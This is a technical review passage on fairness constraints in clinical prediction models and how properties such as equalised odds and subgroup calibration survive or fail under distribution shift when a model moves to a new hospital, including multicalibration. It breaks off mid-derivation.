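# Fairness constraints in clinical prediction models and their effect on performance at new hospitals

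## Clinical prediction models, fairness constraints and the move to a new hospital

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will die, deteriorate or return to hospital. Doctors and managers use the estimate to decide who gets a biopsy, an intensive care bed or an early discharge. These models often work better for some groups of patients than for others, so some developers add a fairness constraint, which requires, during or after training, that some measure of performance or prediction be equal or nearly equal across groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, sex or age. Developers usually check the constraint on patients from the home hospital, meaning the hospital or hospitals whose data went into the model. The model may then be adopted by a new hospital, meaning one that contributed no data to development,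 where the patients, equipment and record-keeping habits are different. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint helps, does harm or stops working there.

### A model that moves between Dresden and Boston

These models are often built to predict death in intensive care. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to records of 25,062 patients at the university hospital in Dresden, and again to 94,458 records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each model used 28 routine features from the first 24 hours of a stay, such as age, heart rate and blood lactate, to estimate the probability that the patient would die in the unit.

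They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The strongest model reached about 0.90 in Dresden and 0.89 in Boston on patients from its own hospital. Every model did worse on patients from the other hospital, with drops ranging from 0.06 for plain logistic regression to 0.115 for a neural network.

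Part of the problem was how data were recorded. Dresden probably entered room air, which is 21% oxygen, for patients who were not on a ventilator, so the average inspired oxygen there was 31%, compared with 55% in Boston. Low inspired oxygen raised the predicted risk of death in the Boston models and lowered it in the Dresden models. Heart rate had a similar relation to death in both places, with the lowest risk at 70 to 80 beats a minute.

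External validation tests a finished model on patients from a new hospital or population, and most developers skip it. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care, of which 84 included an external validation. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and one in twenty gained more than 0.05. The average depends heavily on a few American sources, since 70 of the 84 studies used one or both of two public US databases.

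### Ranking, calibration and errors

AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. A model with risk score R is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r, where Y = 1 for a patient who has the outcome. For example, of the patients with a score of 20%, 20% have the outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) imagines dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUROC would not change, but doctors who followed the model would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

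The effect is milder when real scores are used in new places. The Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 was developed on children's intensive care admissions in Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Engerström, Daham and colleagues (2026), in *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden*, applied it to 19,183 Swedish admissions and found an AUROC of 0.93, but only 0.69 observed deaths for each predicted death. When they re-estimated its coefficients on Swedish data, the ratio in a held-out fifth of the admissions rose to 0.92 in children's units and 0.96 in general ones, and the AUROC hardly changed. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that a change of place or time typically harms calibration more than ranking. In one of their examples, a model for death from COVID-19, the ratio of observed to predicted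 deaths in a new cohort could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.23 and 1.89. Rockenschaub and colleagues computed the average loss of AUROC, which would not reflect such calibration failures.

Calibration matters because doctors act when a predicted risk passes a cut-off. For the ovarian cancer model, a common cut-off is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. If the model overestimates risk, doctors unknowingly accept more unnecessary operations per malignant tumour. The model flags patients whose risk passes the cut-off (Ŷ = 1) and does not flag the rest (Ŷ = 0). Sensitivity, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags.

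### Four definitions of fairness

Most fairness criteria take one of these quantities and require it to be the same in every group. The difference between groups in the chosen quantity is the fairness gap. With A for the patient's group, and death as the outcome, the four criteria that recur in the clinical literature are these:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The model flags the same share of patients in each group, however many of them die.
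- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. The model catches the same share of deaths in each group and raises a false alarm for the same share of survivors.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every a. The model misses the same share of deaths in each group, and false alarms may differ.
- Subgroup calibration: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every a and every r. A risk of 20% means one death in five, whichever group the patient belongs to.

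Demographic parity and the two error-rate criteria also have a stricter form, which applies to the score R instead of the flag and guarantees equality at every cut-off. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) uses this form in its experiments.

Few people defend demographic parity as a goal for risk prediction. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity, and objected that demographic parity lets a developer select people carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages selected match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group. In the emergency department data that Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues used in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction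 Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025), 39% of visits by White patients to the Boston hospital ended in admission, against 14% of visits by Black patients. They chose other criteria because demographic parity would have pushed the predicted rates far from both figures.

The argument assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Admission is a doctor's decision, so if doctors under-admit Black patients, a model perfectly calibrated to their decisions will repeat the error. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues argue that criteria of this kind can mislead when the recorded outcome is a biased proxy for the outcome that matters.

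### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that an imperfect model cannot have both subgroup calibration and equalised odds when the outcome rate differs between groups. This holds even for a weaker form of equalised odds, which requires only that the average score among patients with the outcome be the same in each group, and that the average score among patients without the outcome be the same in each group.

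The reasoning fits in a few lines. Call those two averages s₁ and s₀, and let p be the outcome rate in a group. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to p, so

p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, which rearranges to s₀ = (1 − s₁) · p/(1 − p).

If p differs between the two groups, the equation can hold in both only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly equal outcome rates or nearly perfect prediction.

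Here is an invented case, with a model that gives only two scores, 55% and 5%, and flags everyone with the higher one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 100 | 200 |
| Patients with a score of 55% | 100, of whom 55 die | 300, of whom 165 die |
| Patients with a score of 5% | 900, of whom 45 die | 700, of whom 35 die |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 82.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 16.9% |

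The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its error rates differ widely between them. It misses almost half of the deaths in group 1, and the share of survivors it wrongly flags is three times as large in group 2. If the model is forced to have the same error rates in group 2 as in group 1, it flags 110 of the 200 deaths and 40 of the 800 survivors in group 2. A flag then means a different risk in each group, since 73% of flagged patients die in group 2 and 55% in group 1.

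Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that predict reoffending, reached a closely related result through a single identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity,

where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Hold PPV and sensitivity equal across groups, and any difference in p has to show up in the false positive rate.

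A model can be calibrated in each subgroup and also have equal error rates across groups at a single cut-off. In the example, a developer could keep the matched error rates and relabel the two scores in group 2 as 73% and 11%, which restores subgroup calibration. Sensitivity and false positive rate are then equal across groups at a cut-off of 30%, but at a cut-off of 10% the model flags everybody in group 2 and a tenth of group 1. When a model is said to have both properties, it is therefore worth asking at which cut-off.

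The exception for equal outcome rates may no longer apply when a model moves to a new hospital, because outcome rates can differ between hospitals. Suppose two groups die at the same rate at the home hospital, and an imperfect model's scores satisfy both criteria there. If the groups die at different rates at the new hospital, the scores must fail at least one of the criteria there.

### Why developers add constraints, and where

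Lett and colleagues give a typical motive for fairness constraints: Black and Hispanic patients already wait longer in American emergency departments, and a model that speeds up admissions without regard to group could narrow, preserve or widen that gap. Developers choose a fairness criterion based on the harm they fear most. Those worried that scores will push one group down the queue can require calibration within each subgroup, while those worried about wrongly sending more of one group home can require low miss rates in every group.

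American law provides another motive for fairness constraints. A federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids covered health providers to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those traits as inputs. That pressure may now be weaker for race. In 2026 the US health department stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal harm from a practice that is neutral on its face, as a test of discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights provision on race, colour and national origin (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). An unconstrained model, fitted only to minimise average error, is a neutral practice that can have unequal effects.

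Developers can intervene at three points. They can change the data, for instance by giving more weight to patients from a small group. They can change the training, usually by minimising the ordinary prediction error plus λ times a penalty that grows with the fairness gap, where a larger λ narrows the gap but worsens the fit. Or they can change the model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues use different cut-offs for different groups, while multicalibration, which extends subgroup calibration to many overlapping groups, corrects the scores. All three approaches rely on what the home hospital's data show about groups and outcomes. For example, Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs come from the joint distribution of score, group and outcome in the development data, and that distribution may be different at the new hospital.

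How much performance a model loses to a fairness constraint at its home hospital varies a great deal. Pfohl and colleagues tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, and found that penalizing differences between groups' predictions worsened performance within groups in almost all of them. Lett and colleagues tried two methods, correcting scores for subgroup calibration and training models to keep miss rates low, and AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original with both.

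### Accuracy that travels and fairness that travels

To find out whether a fairness constraint changes accuracy and calibration at a new hospital, researchers need to test the constrained model and an otherwise identical unconstrained model on that hospital's patients. They can check whether the constrained model stays fair by comparing its fairness gap at the original and new hospitals. The unconstrained model's gap at the new hospital is also useful, because the constrained model's gap may have grown but still be smaller than it would have been without the constraint.

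A fairness constraint can improve a model's accuracy at a new hospital without keeping it fair. Suppose the constrained model has an AUROC of 0.82 there and the unconstrained one 0.80, but the constrained model's gap in sensitivity between men and women has grown from one percentage point at the original hospital to nine.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs was less fair across age groups when tested on patients from another country. On cases from the American teledermatology service that supplied the training data, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it was 12.86 points. The Colombian cases differed in patient age, mix of conditions and photographs,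 all at once. The model had no fairness constraint, so the result shows that fairness at one site can be lost at another, but not whether a constrained model would have stayed fairer.

A model can become more accurate without becoming fairer. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined a model for predicting prolonged opioid use after its transfer to the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers. Retraining raised the AUROC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with earlier opioid exposure and those with other severe illnesses.

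A model can also meet fairness criteria at a new hospital even if its predictions are useless. One that gives every patient the same score satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds at every hospital, but ranks patients no better than chance.

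## How hospitals differ, and which fairness properties survive

A useful model bases its scores on patients' features, so its fairness at a new hospital depends on how the patients and records there differ from those at the original hospital. Statisticians call any such difference a distribution shift.

Let X stand for the features that the model uses, which may include the patient's group A, and let H stand for the hospital. The joint distribution of group, features and outcome at any hospital can be split in two ways:

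P(A, X, Y) = P(A) · P(X | A) · P(Y | X, A) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | Y, A).

Here P(A) is the mix of groups, P(X | A) is the distribution of features within a group, and P(Y | A) is how common the outcome is within it. P(Y | X, A) is the risk for patients in a group with given features, and P(X | Y, A) is the distribution of features among patients in a group with or without the outcome. Each kind of shift changes some of these factors, and each fairness criterion depends on only some of them.

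### What has to stay the same

Equalised odds concerns sensitivity and the false positive rate, which both have the form P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a). Because the flag Ŷ is a fixed function of the features X, the proportion of, say, women who died that the model flags depends only on the distribution of X among those women. If the distribution of X is the same at both hospitals for every combination of group and outcome, each group keeps its sensitivity and false positive rate. Statisticians write this condition as X ⊥ H | Y, A, meaning that the features are independent of the hospital given outcome and group. Under this condition the fairness gap also stays the same, so a gap of nine percentage points at the original hospital is nine points at the new one.

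*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) sets out this condition and related ones. Equal opportunity requires the features to match only among patients who have the outcome. Demographic parity concerns P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), so it requires X ⊥ H | A, meaning that each group as a whole has the same distribution of features at both hospitals.

For calibration to survive at a new hospital, patients with the same features must have the same risk there as at the original hospital (Y ⊥ H | X, A), but this isn't quite enough. Suppose that half the patients with a score of 20% have a true risk of 10% and the other half have a true risk of 30%. The score is right on average at the original hospital, but it is too low at a new hospital that receives mostly the riskier half, even though the risk for any given features is the same. Van Amsterdam (2024) proved in *A causal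 viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that calibration survives if the score equals the true risk for every combination of features at the original hospital, and if the new hospital has no patients with combinations that never occurred at the original one. Few real models are likely to meet these conditions exactly.

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a property can survive by luck when its condition fails.

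### The kinds of shift, one at a time

Group-mix shift changes only P(A). Singh and colleagues mention an acute kidney injury model developed on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in which women were severely underrepresented. If the women at a general hospital resembled the women in those records, moving the model there would be a group-mix shift. Demographic parity, equalised odds and subgroup calibration would all survive, because each depends only on what happens within each group.

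Overall figures can still change a lot when the mix of groups changes. The invented two-score model described earlier has a sensitivity of 55% in group 1 and 82.5% in group 2, where deaths are twice as common. With equal numbers in the two groups, it identifies 73% of all patients who die. If nine patients in ten come from group 1, it identifies 60%, although its sensitivity in each group is unchanged.

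The other kinds of shift change what happens within groups. In this example, the same model flags everyone scored 55% and nobody scored 5%, but the two groups are now identical at the home hospital, so the model satisfies both subgroup calibration and equalised odds there. Group 1 stays the same everywhere, and the table shows 1,000 patients from group 2 at three new hospitals.

| Group 2 | Home | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift | Concept shift |
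|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 200 | 200 | 145 |
| Flagged patients | 100 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 82.5% | 55% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 16.9% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Deaths among patients scored 55% | 55% | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Deaths among patients scored 5% | 5% | 5% | 11% | 10% |

Covariate shift changes P(X | A) but not the risk for patients with given features. Referral patterns often cause it. Van Amsterdam's example is a model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes, developed in general practice and then used in a diabetes clinic. The clinic's patients have more risk factors, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in either place. In the table, the new hospital receives group 2 patients mainly when they are very ill, so 300 of them have the high score instead of 100. Both scores are still correct, but sensitivity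 rises to 82.5% in group 2 and stays at 55% in group 1, so equalised odds no longer holds.

A model's ability to rank patients can also vary with the mix of diagnoses. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model developed on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals to predict death within 14 days. Its AUROC was 0.87 for infectious diseases, 0.77 for tumours and 0.75 for a category of mostly palliative care patients. The AUROC might therefore be lower at a hospital with a large cancer ward, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

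Prevalence shift changes P(Y | A) and leaves P(X | Y, A) alone. For example, a model that detects strokes on brain scans might move from an ordinary hospital to a stroke centre, where far more of the scanned patients have had one. If a stroke looks the same on a scan in both places, sensitivity and the false positive rate stay put in each group, and so does equalised odds. Calibration fails, by an amount that follows from Bayes' theorem. If the outcome rate in a group moves from p to p′, then

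new odds at a given score = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)].

In the table, the death rate in group 2 rises from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. A score of 55%, or odds of 1.22, now corresponds to odds of 2.75, a risk of 73%. A hospital that knows the new outcome rate in each group can correct the scores with one odds multiplier per group.

Group 2 has the same death rate under covariate shift as under prevalence shift, but the model loses equalised odds under covariate shift and calibration under prevalence shift. A higher death rate at the new hospital is therefore not enough to determine which property is at risk.

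If the odds of the outcome change by the same factor in every group, a model that was calibrated in each group becomes miscalibrated by the same amount in all of them. Comparing the groups' calibration curves would show no gap, although every curve would be off. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* for data that over- or under-represent patients with the outcome, when the sampling depends only on the outcome.

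If the sampling also depends on the group, the curves separate. In one of their simulations, the home data included 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A score of 20% from a model that fits each group's home data perfectly then corresponds to a true risk of 29% in the first group and 44% in the second.

Concept shift changes P(Y | X, A), so patients with the same recorded features have a different risk at the new hospital. One cause is a difference in how hospitals code the outcome. In the table, the home hospital counts only deaths on the ward, while the new one also counts deaths in the month after discharge. That adds 45 deaths in group 2, all among patients with the low score. Sensitivity in that group drops to 38%, and patients with a score of 5% now have a 10% risk. The model still flags 100 patients because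 their features haven't changed, so demographic parity survives, but error-based fairness and calibration are both lost.

Differences in how hospitals measure the features do more damage. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, point to different measurement protocols and tests from different manufacturers. If the new hospital's analyser reads high, a patient with a given recorded value there is healthier than a patient with the same value at the original hospital. The distribution of recorded features and the risk associated with each value both change, so any fairness criterion can fail. Van Calster and colleagues also list differences in scanners, clinicians' subjective judgements and local habits in ordering laboratory tests.

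The error may also affect only one group. Singh and colleagues give an example in which a measurement X is accurate for everyone at home, but a fault at the new hospital adds γ to it for patients in group 1 (A = 1). A linear model predicts β₀ + β₁X + β₂A. At home, X averages one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0, so the gap between the groups' average predictions is β₁ + β₂. A developer can make this gap zero by choosing β₂ = −β₁, but it then becomes β₁γ at the new hospital. The home data contain no information about γ, so no constraint imposed there can guard against it.

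Compound shift combines several of these changes. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that produces different images and is easier for some groups of patients to access, so features, group mix and prevalence all change at once. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) says that most real shifts are compound, and Schrouff and colleagues found compound shifts in both their skin images and their intensive care records.

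The next table sums up the theory. "Not guaranteed" means that the property may still hold by coincidence.

| Shift | What changes | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Subgroup calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mix | P(A) | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Covariate | P(X given A) | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Survives if the score was right for every combination of features |
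| Prevalence | P(Y given A) | Not guaranteed | Survives | Fails, but one multiplier per group repairs it |
| Concept, with features unchanged | P(Y given X and A) | Survives | Not guaranteed | Fails |
| Compound | Several | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### Diagnosis and prognosis

Prevalence shift preserves equalised odds but breaks calibration, and covariate shift can do the reverse. Van Amsterdam connects this to the direction of cause and effect. A prognostic model usually uses causes, such as age and cholesterol, to predict a later effect, such as a heart attack. Hospitals then differ mainly in how common the causes are, which is covariate shift. A diagnostic model usually uses symptoms to predict the disease that caused them, and hospitals differ mainly in how common the disease is, which is prevalence shift. On this reasoning, subgroup calibration should hold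 up better at new hospitals for prognostic models, and equalised odds should hold up better for diagnostic models.

Van Amsterdam tested part of this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic, and the data had no usable measure of calibration, so that half of the theory went untested. The division between diagnostic and prognostic models is also crude, because diagnostic models often include causes such as age, and systematic reviews have found that the sensitivity of diagnostic tests varies with prevalence.

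Equalised odds and subgroup calibration are both guaranteed to carry over to a new hospital only in a narrow case. If P(X | Y, A) and P(Y | X, A) are both the same at two hospitals, and no feature makes the outcome certain, then the joint distribution of features and outcome within each group is also the same, so the hospitals can differ only in their mix of groups. Van Amsterdam similarly argues that when AUROC and calibration both stay the same in external validation, the most likely reason is that the two hospitals were too similar to test the model.

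A hospital with some labelled data of its own can check which factors have changed. For example, Schrouff and colleagues reweight the patients at two sites so that age and sex match, then compare the diagnoses. Any remaining difference suggests that the site affects diagnosis directly. When they compared a dataset with itself, the test gave false positives in 2% to 8.5% of runs, against an expected 5%. When they removed younger acne patients from one copy, it correctly detected changes in age and diagnosis but not in the images. With few patients the test can miss a real shift, so finding no shift doesn't prove that a fairness property will carry over.

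### Choosing features that travel

Singh and colleagues turned the conditions into a method for building a fair model without data from the new hospital. A developer first draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and adds arrows from the hospital to whatever they expect to change. The method then looks for a set of features that meets two conditions. The outcome must be independent of the hospital given those features, so that the developer can estimate accuracy from home data. The features must also satisfy the independence condition for the chosen fairness criterion, so that the constraint means the same thing in both places.

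The algorithm fits a model on every possible subset of the features. It then chooses the subset with the lowest error on home data among those that meet both conditions according to the graph, and trains a model on it with an ordinary fairness constraint. If no subset qualifies, it returns no model. The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of features, reaching about 268 million for 28 features, so Singh and colleagues suggest discarding unhelpful features first.

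The running example is a model that diagnoses flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Sites differ in their share of children and in whether patients or clinicians take the temperature. The method drops temperature because its meaning changes between sites. In simulations with a large shift, a model that used all the features lost accuracy at the new site. Dropping temperature kept accuracy steady but made the error rates more unequal, and adding an equalised odds constraint corrected that with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was small, this protection was unnecessary and the method reduced accuracy.

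Singh and colleagues proved that their model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model across all hospitals that meet the two conditions. The proof covers demographic parity, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, each on its own, but not equalised odds, which they used in the main experiments.

They also tested the method on predicting acute kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive care patients. They split the patients at random into a "home" and a "new" set, cut the share of women in the home set from 40% to 25%, and deleted a blood test, blood urea nitrogen, from half of the new set. A model that left out this test did better on the new set than one that used every feature. Adding the fairness constraint then reduced the largest violation of equalised odds by 47% and lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy suited to rarer outcomes, by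 0.8%. This is weak evidence about real hospitals, because all the patients came from one database and the researchers made only changes that the method can handle.

Under real shifts, the method often has few or no usable features. If the hospital affects the outcome directly, for instance through different coding or treatment, no set of features can make the outcome independent of the hospital, so every subset fails the first condition. If the hospital changes how a disease appears in the images, the images fail the second condition for equalised odds. Schrouff and colleagues found that in a simple diagnostic graph this leaves only demographic data, so the model would have to diagnose patients from their age and sex. In their intensive care data, no recorded feature qualified, which leaves only a model that gives every patient the same score.

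Singh and colleagues regard an empty result as a safeguard, since the developer learns that no guarantee is available. But the safeguard depends on the graph being correct. Developers need labelled patients from the new hospital to check the conditions for any fairness property except demographic parity, so a developer who leaves out an arrow may get a model with a false guarantee.

### Unconstrained models at American hospitals

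Three of the same researchers later measured how much models without a fairness constraint vary between hospitals. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (2022), Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues used records of 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from 14 features, mostly vital signs and laboratory values from the first 24 hours. Race was not one of the features.

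The main comparison covers fewer hospitals than the headline number. To have enough patients, the researchers transferred models only among the ten largest hospitals, using 1,631 stays from each and repeating the process on 100 random samples. In a separate analysis, they pooled all the hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays from each.

They measured calibration by its slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. For race, they compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The false negative rate is the share of deaths the model misses.

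| Median (middle half of results) | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the new site | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.83) | 0.80 (0.80 to 0.81) |
| Change in AUROC from home | −0.018 (−0.065 to +0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to +0.016) |
| Calibration slope at the new site | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Gap in false negative rates, in percentage points | 9 (5 to 17) | 4 (2 to 7) |
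| Gap in calibration slope | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.29) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.17) |

Models typically lost little AUROC when moved to a new hospital, and AUROC improved in at least a quarter of the moves. Some models did much worse. The model from the hospital with the most stays, where mortality was unusually low, typically lost 0.087 in AUROC and 0.31 in calibration slope.

Racial gaps did not follow the same pattern as AUROC and calibration, so a hospital could not have predicted its gap from those usual checks. Some models missed more deaths among minority patients, while others missed more among other patients. Between regions, the gap in false negative rates changed by −33% to +65% relative to the home region.

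Part of this variation is probably noise. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At the 4% to 9% mortality typical of hospitals in the study, three to seven of them would have died, so missing one more death would raise the false negative rate by at least 14 points. The researchers also reported the gaps as absolute values, which chance alone pushes above zero. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the average gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4.

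Singh and colleagues used an algorithm that infers a causal graph from data to explain the variation. In that graph, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values. Race directly affected nine features, four of which also varied by hospital. The researchers concluded that patients of the same race have different clinical profiles at different hospitals, so what a model learns about a group at one hospital may not fit that group at another.

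That explanation fits the gaps in false negative rates, which covariate shift would produce. It fits the poor calibration slopes less well, because calibration can hold under covariate shift. Small samples are another plausible cause of the poor slopes. Each hospital's model was trained on about 1,470 stays, including perhaps 60 to 140 deaths, and the researchers interpreted slopes of around 0.8 as a sign of overfitting. The regional models had slopes close to 1, but they had both more data and a wider range of hospitals, so the study can't separate the two causes.

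Patient data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the loss of AUROC or calibration.

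## Subgroup calibration and the argument that it helps transfer

As the earlier example of a 20% score showed, a model can be calibrated at the home hospital and miscalibrated at a new one just because the mix of patients has changed. Subgroup calibration removes part of this problem. If the score is right in each group, it stays right on average when the same groups arrive in different proportions. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a fairness constraint to help at a new hospital, and it is strongest for multicalibration, which covers many overlapping groups.

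### The multicalibration algorithm

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration together with an algorithm that achieves it. The developer lists the groups, then chooses a bin width λ (say ten percentage points) and a tolerance α (say one point). The algorithm has six steps:

1. Start with any predictions. The original version gives everyone 50%, but the scores of a trained model also work.
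2. Sort the predictions into bins of width λ.
3. Take one group and one bin. The patients in that group whose predictions fall in that bin form a cell. Skip the cell if it holds less than a fraction αλ of the group.
4. Compare the cell's mean prediction with its event rate. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every prediction in the cell, keeping predictions between 0 and 100%.
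5. Go on to the next cell, and keep going round until no cell needs correcting.
6. Replace each prediction with the average of its bin.

Suppose a model gives the same 12% risk to all 1,000 patients at the home hospital. In group 1, 80 of 800 patients (10%) have the outcome, and in group 2, 40 of 200 (20%) do. The algorithm therefore subtracts two percentage points from the predictions in group 1 and adds eight in group 2. If the list of subgroups also included smokers, who are found in both groups, a correction for smokers could make group 1 miscalibrated again, which is why the algorithm needs repeated passes.

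The process ends because each correction brings the predictions closer to the patients' true risks. The sum of squared differences between predictions and true risks over N patients is at most N, and each correction lowers it by at least α²/16 per patient in the cell. If the smallest group contains a fraction γ of all patients, the smallest cell holds αλγN of them, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections.

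The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee, the number of patients required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in proportion to 1/α^5.5 and 1/γ^1.5, where α is the tolerance and γ is the size of the smallest group. Halving the tolerance therefore requires about 45 times as many patients, and halving the size of the smallest group requires almost three times as many. Reusing the same patients for every check also risks fitting noise, since the choice of cells depends on earlier corrections. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a general version of the procedure that measures each error on separate validation data and stops early. The developer does not have to list every group, because an "auditor", a simple regression model fitted to the current errors, finds the patients whose predictions are most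 wrong.

Multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement, drops the bins and requires only that each group's mean prediction match its event rate. It needs less data, since halving the tolerance requires only four times as many patients, but it allows absurd predictions. If everyone in a group has a 50% risk, a model that gives half of them 0% and the other half 100% is multiaccurate. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The weakest condition above multiaccuracy also requires the average of f × (Y − f) to be near zero in each group, where f is the prediction and Y the outcome. This rules out the example, because the patients given 100% have the outcome only half the time.

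Some developers build the requirement into training instead. Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, did this for survival models, which estimate the probability that a patient is still free of an event at each future time. They trained a neural network to minimise the usual prediction error while requiring each subgroup's average predicted survival curve to match the observed one. This controls subgroup averages at each time, so it resembles multiaccuracy more than full multicalibration. Suttaket and Kok argue that correcting a finished model wastes information because the correction uses only a small validation set. On three clinical datasets, their network was better calibrated than four other survival models, both overall and within subgroups.

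In theory, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated model's mean squared distance from the true risks is at most 6α greater than that of the best model under consideration, where α is the calibration tolerance, and that large corrections make a model more accurate. But the 6α bound is loose. A tolerance of 0.01 allows an increase of 0.06, while predicting 10% for everyone, when the event rate is 10%, gives an error of at most 0.09.

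In Ye and Li's simulations, more groups and finer bins improved calibration but slightly raised overall error when limited data made the cells small. Multicalibration still beat the uncorrected model, but ordinary boosting, which uses the same data to reduce overall error, did better.

### Why it should help at a new hospital

The argument for a transfer benefit comes from splitting a model's average error at the new hospital into two parts. Let m_home(X) and m_new(X) be the true risks of patients with features X at the two hospitals. Let w(X) be the frequency of such patients at the new hospital divided by their frequency at home, so that w = 2 for patients who are twice as common there. Then

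E_new[Y − f] = E_new[m_new(X) − f(X)]

= E_new[m_home(X) − f(X)] + E_new[m_new(X) − m_home(X)]

= E_home[w(X) · (Y − f(X))] + E_new[m_new(X) − m_home(X)].

The middle line adds and subtracts m_home. The last line holds because averaging over the new hospital's patients is the same as averaging over home patients with weights w. This works only if every kind of patient at the new hospital also occurs at home.

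The mix error is E_home[w(X) · (Y − f(X))]. It comes from mistakes the model already makes at home, which get more or less weight when the mix of patients changes. The risk change is E_new[m_new(X) − m_home(X)]. It doesn't contain f, so no correction to the model at home can reduce it.

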